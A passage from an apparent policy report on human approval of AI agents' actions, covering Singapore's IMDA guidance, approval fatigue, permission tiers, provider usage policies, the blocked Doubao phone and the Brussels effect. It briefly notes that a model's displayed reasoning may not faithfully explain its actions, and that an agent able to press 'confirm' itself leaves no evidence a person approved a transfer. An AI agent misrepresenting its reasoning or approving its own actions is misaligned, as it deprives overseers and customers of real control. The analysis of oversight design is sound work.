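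Rejecting a loan fits IMDA's high-stakes category, although its examples of high-risk fields are healthcare and law. In a case study close to lending, Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on how clients acquired their wealth. The agents can't make credit decisions, and designated staff must approve the memos. This shows that a bank can get useful work from agents without letting them refuse anyone, but a single volunteered example can't show how common this is.

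Freezing an account is the hardest of the six to classify. The bank could call a freeze reversible because a clerk can lift it in seconds, but IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations. Nadia's payment to her supplier had already bounced by the time a clerk could have restored her credit line on Monday.

The reason for the freeze also matters. If someone had stolen Nadia's card, waiting until Monday could have let the thief spend her whole credit line, so she would have wanted the agent to act at once. But the bank was worried about its own losses. By waiting, it risked at most the part of the 3,000 that she hadn't yet borrowed, and probably much less, because she might well have repaid it. An agent could reasonably freeze accounts on its own for suspected fraud but need a person's approval for credit risk.

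### Approval fatigue

If a cautious organisation responds to these uncertainties by requiring confirmation before every action, people may review each request less carefully. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent task impractical at scale, and warns that it can cause "alert fatigue", in which people stop paying proper attention to requests.

Requiring approval for fewer of an agent's actions can prevent more harm. Suppose an employee has an hour a day to review an agent's 400 actions, four of which would be harmful. If all 400 need approval, the employee has nine seconds for each and might catch one of the four. If only the 20 riskiest need approval, the employee has three minutes for each and might catch three-quarters of the harmful actions among them, which is three if all four are in that group.

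This works only if the organisation chooses its confirmation steps well. If just one of the four harmful actions is among the 20, the employee catches 0.75 on average, fewer than the one they would catch by checking everything. With these detection rates, the shorter list is better only when it contains more than a third of the harmful actions. An organisation therefore needs to check some of the actions that didn't require approval to learn what its list is missing.

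IMDA recommends that agents ask for approval with short requests that make the risk clear, rather than with long logs. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language. For example, it can tell the user that a command will copy a database without changing the original.

A plain explanation helps only if it is accurate. If the same model plans the action and writes the explanation, one misunderstanding could affect both. IMDA cautions that the reasoning a model displays may not faithfully explain its actions. An approval screen for a payment should therefore take the recipient and the amount from the payment system, not the agent's summary.

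IMDA also suggests that organisations could require people to write a justification before approving or rejecting a high-risk action. Doing this for routine requests would quickly become tiring.

### Alternatives to asking every time

Sorting actions into permission tiers can reduce the number of requests. Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, did this for its internal IT requests. It considered how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human oversight was realistic.

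| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the employee who made the request confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

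Engineers therefore approve fewer than a third of the requests, and the agent can't act on the most dangerous ones. But the boundaries between tiers are debatable, because an access request in the first tier can have much the same effect as a permissions change in the third. Both may let someone see confidential files. Dayos treats everything in the first tier as fully reversible, but revoking access doesn't reverse the disclosure if someone has already read a file.

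The delay before an audit matters as well. An employee will notice a mistaken password reset immediately, and it is a nuisance for an hour or so. If a bank audited its agent's credit freezes every two weeks, some customers whose credit was frozen by mistake could go without it for most of that time.

One approval can also cover several actions. In CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while a user can approve a type of command permanently for a project. The system can still request approval again if a later command looks suspicious. IMDA recommends authorisations that are narrow, time-limited and not transferable to another agent. It adds that people generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

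A standing approval saves the user from having to approve each action, but the user gives it before knowing the details of those actions. China's point 6 doesn't specify how precise an authorisation must be, which is a serious gap. If Nadia could authorise everything with one tick when she installed her agent, there would be little practical difference between decisions that need her authorisation and decisions the agent makes alone.

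Organisations can also let an agent work freely where it can't do much damage. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found that its staff were receiving too many approval requests from coding agents, so it allowed sandboxes, isolated environments in which an agent can run some commands without asking each time. It had also started with low-risk systems and its own employees before extending the tools to other agencies. A sandbox is less useful for the bank's agent, because a freeze only has an effect in the real account.

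Both countries also recommend automated checks. China's Opinions call for tools that detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and for records that let people trace what an agent did. IMDA suggests alerts for repeated failures or attempts at unauthorised access, and using agents to monitor other agents. These checks can run at any hour, but they find only what someone designed them to look for. The agent that froze Nadia's credit line had permission to do so, so it might not have triggered any alert.

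A narrower permission would have suited Nadia's case better. The bank could let the agent block new borrowing over a weekend while honouring payments that customers had already scheduled. Her supplier would have received the money on Saturday, and a clerk with both sets of bank statements could have decided on Monday whether to freeze the rest of her credit line.

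## Whether national differences change how agents are designed

If one country's law requires a bank to narrow its agent's permissions, the bank could make the same change everywhere or keep the old permissions wherever the law allows them. The choice matters most to people in countries with weak rules, who might get a safer agent because of another country's law.

In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can shape rules on privacy, competition, health and the environment worldwide without other governments' agreement. A company adapts its product to EU law to keep its European customers, then often sells the same version elsewhere to avoid the cost of following several sets of rules.

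### Bradford's five conditions

In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions, all of which must hold. Applied to human review, they are:

1. The country has such a large consumer market that companies can't afford to leave it.
2. Its authorities have the capacity to enforce its rules.
3. It chooses strict rules on human review.
4. The rules cover something that can't move abroad to escape them, such as the country's consumers.
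5. Varying the product by country costs companies more than selling the strict version everywhere.

The EU has the large market that the first condition requires. China, India and Brazil do too, but a market's size has little effect on foreign companies that can't sell there. China blocks Google, so the right to refuse in Article 24 gives Google little reason to redesign anything. Bradford thought in 2021 that only the EU met all five conditions, and that China would first have to open its market properly. In a small country such as Kenya, a provider that found the procedure for notice and reconsideration too expensive could stop selling there and probably lose little.

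Enforcement is weak almost everywhere. Outside Europe, only Brazil has a substantial public record of people using a rule on automated decisions. In the EU, many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, though companies may prepare early.

The third condition depends on ranking rules by strictness, which is hard to do for human review. Chinese law lets people refuse a solely automated decision, Quebec's law lets them make their case to staff who can review it, and Canada's directive requires a human to make some government decisions. A product built for one of these rules doesn't necessarily satisfy the others. In South Korea, having a clerk approve every rejection could even deprive applicants of their rights.

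The fourth condition has the strongest support. A lender that moves its servers abroad still has borrowers in the country, and data protection laws usually cover them. Brazil's LGPD, for example, applies to companies that offer services to people in Brazil, even if they process the data elsewhere.

### Building an approval step and staffing it

Bradford considers the fifth condition the most useful because it explains why companies standardise some products and vary others. Human review only partly meets this condition, since a provider builds an approval step once but a deployer has to staff it every day.

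*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses the cost of meeting a strict standard, the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal would have required providers to build human oversight into high-risk systems, for instance with a stop button. The European Commission estimated that its requirements together would add at most 6–10% to investment in developing such systems, while a study the Commission had commissioned estimated up to 17%. Providers would pay much of this only once and could then sell the same version in other countries at little extra cost.

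Each human approval takes staff time, so a company can save hours by requiring approval only in countries that mandate it. Suppose a bank's agent proposes 60,000 credit freezes a year across several countries, 6,000 of them in a country that requires a person to approve each one. If an approval takes ten minutes, staff would spend 1,000 hours a year approving those 6,000, or 10,000 hours approving all 60,000. Even if engineers needed 200 hours a year to maintain a separate setting for that country, the bank would save 8,800 hours a year.

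Bradford also describes legal, technical and reputational reasons for keeping one version. The legal reason applies to a global merger, which companies can't complete in one country and abandon in another, but a bank can easily have staff approve freezes in one country only. The technical reason is stronger for the model itself, because developers can train a model to ask before it acts, and training a different model for each country would be expensive. But a bank can also enforce an approval step through its account system, however the model was trained. Reputation might matter if customers discovered that the bank reviewed freezes only in a neighbouring country, but most would have no way to find out.

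An expensive rule can even lead a company to make separate versions of its product. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that if Google had to publish its whole search model, it might keep one algorithm for the EU and another for everyone else, because publication would help people manipulate the rankings. Strict laws on human review are therefore more likely to lead companies to offer software for approving an agent's actions in other countries than to provide staff there to use it.

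### What three American providers require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require human involvement in high-stakes uses of their AI, and none of them sets a different requirement for each country.

The most detailed rules are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Before a customer acts on a high-risk recommendation from one of Anthropic's models, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the person affected that it used AI. These requirements cover approving as well as refusing a loan, and reducing or closing a credit line, although Anthropic waives the review for some favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim. Bygrave's contented customer, whose bank offered too small a loan, should therefore get a review without having to complain.

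If Nadia's bank had built its agent on an Anthropic model, the freeze would probably have broken this policy, which sets no minimum size for a credit line. The policy makes an exception for applying a fixed rule where the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". If the bank had instructed the agent to freeze every account with a refused loan and a late phone bill, it could argue that the exception applied and nobody had to review the result.

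OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as credit, employment and essential government services. The October 2025 version referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person. This suits agents better, because a bank might deny that one small step in a chain was a decision. *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which sets out OpenAI's rules for its ChatGPT agent, also prohibits automated decisions in sensitive areas without human involvement.

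Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* requires "human supervision" of automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas, including finance. The version on Google's Chinese web address contains the same clause.

These clauses have different requirements. Anthropic requires approval before the customer acts. OpenAI does not specify whether the review must come before or after the action. A bank might claim to meet Google's requirement with a dashboard of daily totals.

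The companies' stated reasons for revising their usage policies have little to do with national law. Anthropic, in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), attributes its yearly revisions to customer feedback and its models' changing capabilities, adding that the models now do longer and more independent work. OpenAI cites new ways people use its systems, and in its changelog describes the latest change on high-stakes uses as a clarification.

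Exceptions depend more on the customer than on the country. Anthropic may agree tailored terms with some government customers, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners. Anthropic also tells customers to follow local law where that law conflicts with the policy or adds to it. A bank in Quebec, for example, could not cite Anthropic's terms to justify ignoring the right to a hearing under provincial law.

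However, a policy is a condition of use and does not by itself change the product. An agent can still freeze an account at 2 a.m. if the bank has allowed it to do so without approval. Anthropic monitors use of its models and can suspend a customer that breaks the rules, but it would struggle to see whether a clerk spent six seconds or ten minutes on a file. Nadia normally couldn't enforce the policy either, because she isn't a party to the contract.

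The deployer often controls the approval steps. The organisations in Singapore's case studies, for instance, chose their own spending caps and permission tiers to suit the task. A deployer in a country with a strict law could use similar controls to comply without waiting for the provider to redesign the agent.

### Traces of EU law in OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's list of sensitive areas includes migration, critical infrastructure and "product safety components". The last phrase is unusual in a software company's terms but familiar in EU law. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated safety components of certain products as high-risk, along with AI for critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. OpenAI probably borrowed from the EU's list, though it also names housing, which the proposal didn't list separately.

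The timing of an earlier change also suggests that EU law influenced OpenAI's policy. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI recorded an update "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". The AI Act's first bans took effect four days later. One prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's current policy has the same ban and exception, and doesn't limit them to Europe.

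This looks like Bradford's effect, at least in a company's written rules. A worldwide ban on a few uses probably costs OpenAI little, since it loses some customers but doesn't have to pay anyone to review decisions. The evidence is weaker for human review, because OpenAI did not name the law it had in mind and the AI Act's human oversight duties were not yet in force.

### Other reasons to keep a person involved

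Companies in every country have good security reasons to limit agents, for example by making them stop and ask for approval. In *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (2026), Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, describes a Chinese study of six smartphones with AI agents. The agents used accessibility features, designed for people with disabilities, to read private screens and press buttons. On some phones, these features stayed on after the agent had ordered a taxi. An attacker who took control of such an agent could reach bank passwords and chat logs.

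Concern about liability can also lead providers to require human review. Anthropic's policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the customer's decisions, which may help Anthropic argue that a wrongful loan refusal was the customer's fault. A provider would want such a clause even in a country where borrowers had no right to human review.

Companies also need users to trust their agents with money. Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 ranks human control first among the aims for its models. If Microsoft builds its agents on that principle, they should defer to people in both India and Brazil, although the two countries have very different laws.

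### Why Chinese apps blocked the Doubao phone

In early December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a smartphone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into the operating system. The agent could read the screen and tap buttons as a user would, without an app's cooperation. Within days, many of China's largest apps, including WeChat, the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay, had blocked the phone.

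WeChat said the phone had triggered its security controls. Sacks reports that banks couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which made fraud and hacking easier. This also weakens confirmation steps, because if the agent can press "confirm" in a bank's app itself, the bank has no evidence that a person approved the transfer.

The companies also had commercial motives, because an app may lose data, traffic and advertising revenue when an agent does someone's shopping. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Chinese experts disagree about whether security or money mattered more.

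China's rules on automated decisions do not explain the dispute well. The right to refuse had been in force for four years, no rule prevented manufacturers from giving an agent this kind of access, and the government's Opinions on agents came out five months after the phone. Chinese industry contacts told Sacks that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene. The apps had restricted the agent by then.

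Samsung took another approach with the agent on its Galaxy S26, which works mainly through access granted by the companies behind 200 leading apps. Samsung is also developing a fallback that reads the screen and taps like a person. Each company can choose which actions to open to the agent, so a bank could let it check a balance but require the customer to make transfers.

Differences between China's phone market and others shaped the design of the Doubao phone. China blocks Google, so its Android phones lack the Google services that phones elsewhere share. China's largest apps also rarely exchange data. An agent that controls the screen can get around both obstacles, which any maker of agents in China would face whatever the law on human review.

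The law could still change how agents are designed. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, has recommended standards, possibly mandatory ones, under which the agent would pause before a risky action such as a payment and return control to the user. If Chinese regulators adopted this and ByteDance then sold the phone abroad with the same feature, the Chinese rule would affect users in other countries.

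### The EU's decision on Brazil

Rules can also spread when governments copy each other's laws. Bradford suggests that governments may copy EU law because it is a detailed, ready-made model, or because local companies that already follow it lobby for it. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critical account from the American think tank ITIF, puts more weight on fear of losing access to the European market.

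The EU can apply this pressure through adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission declares that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without further authorisation. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but its rules need not be identical. The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Brazil on 26 January 2026.

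The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026) concludes that Brazilian law governs automated decisions in a way "similar to Article 22" of the GDPR. It cites the right to a review under Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the duty to explain the criteria, and the ban on discriminatory processing. It doesn't mention that Article 20 no longer requires a human reviewer, or that Brazil permits solely automated decisions that the EU prohibits in principle.

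The Commission may have seen little need to examine the difference. It reasoned that a company that makes decisions about people whose data it collected in the EU will usually have a direct relationship with them, and so fall under the GDPR anyway. For example, a Brazilian lender with customers in Portugal would have to offer them human intervention, even though it could perhaps give its Brazilian customers an automated review. The lender could comply with both laws by using the same product with a different setting for each country.

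The decision is therefore evidence against strong EU pressure on this point, since Brazil passed the test without restoring the human reviewer. The Commission did interpret one part of Article 20 generously. In its view, a company can't cite trade secrecy to avoid dealing with a request, partly because Brazil's data protection agency can audit the system instead. Nadia could cite that interpretation in Brazil, but it wouldn't bind a Brazilian court.

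### One design, local settings or separate products

A company that sells agents in several countries can respond to their laws in three ways.

| Outcome | What customers get where the law requires no human review | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| One global design | The same approval steps as everyone else | The American providers' usage policies, though these are conditions of use and not product features |
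| Local settings on a common product | The same controls, which the deployer can switch on or off | Spending caps and permission tiers that organisations set for their own agents |
| Separate products | A different agent, or none | Alipay inside and outside China |

Alipay is the clearest case of a Chinese provider offering different products at home and abroad. In China, it combines payments with services such as ride-hailing, and it has opened a portal that lets AI agents use food delivery and financial services. For users outside China, it works more like a basic digital bank card, according to Sacks, so an agent would have much less to control. Sacks attributes such differences to the structure of China's app market, not to a rule on human review.

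Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, is closer to a single product for all countries. Singapore's voluntary framework describes CodeBuddy's approval steps, but no law there requires them. Programmers in any country would want these steps because a mistaken command can delete their work.

The evidence best supports a common product with local settings, though these settings mostly vary by customer organisation rather than by country. The American policies formally set a worldwide minimum, but deployers decide where an agent must stop in practice. National law can still change how a bank uses its agent, even if the provider ships the same software to every bank.

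The companies behind Doubao and Qwen planned to switch off the apps' customised agents by the day China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect, which is a clearer sign of a law changing a product. Those rules don't concern human review of decisions, but a product change timed to a law is the kind of evidence to look for. The evidence would be stronger if the companies named the law as their reason and kept the same features in their apps abroad.

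Comparing countries can also help isolate a law's effect. Suppose a provider's agent asks for approval before 30% of account freezes in both South Korea and Japan. South Korea then requires approval by law, and a year later the share is 80% there and 35% in Japan. Japan's increase suggests that South Korea's share would have risen by about five points without the law, so the other 45 points or so are probably due to the law.

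This comparison fails if the provider changes its product everywhere. If the share rises to 80% in both countries, the law might have had no effect, or it might have had the worldwide effect that Bradford describes. A researcher could then look at rival providers that don't sell in South Korea. If their agents still asked for approval only 30% of the time, the Korean law would be a likely cause of the rise. If their agents also asked 80% of the time, a shared cause such as a security scare would be more plausible, unless the rivals were copying the first provider.

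The EU's postponed duties offer a chance to test whether legal differences change how agents are designed. If providers with European customers make human approval the default for credit decisions shortly before the duties take effect on 2 December 2027, and similar providers without European customers don't, the AI Act will be the most likely reason. If the European providers also leave the new default on for banks in Brazil and India, the law will have changed the product outside Europe, though those banks could still switch it off.
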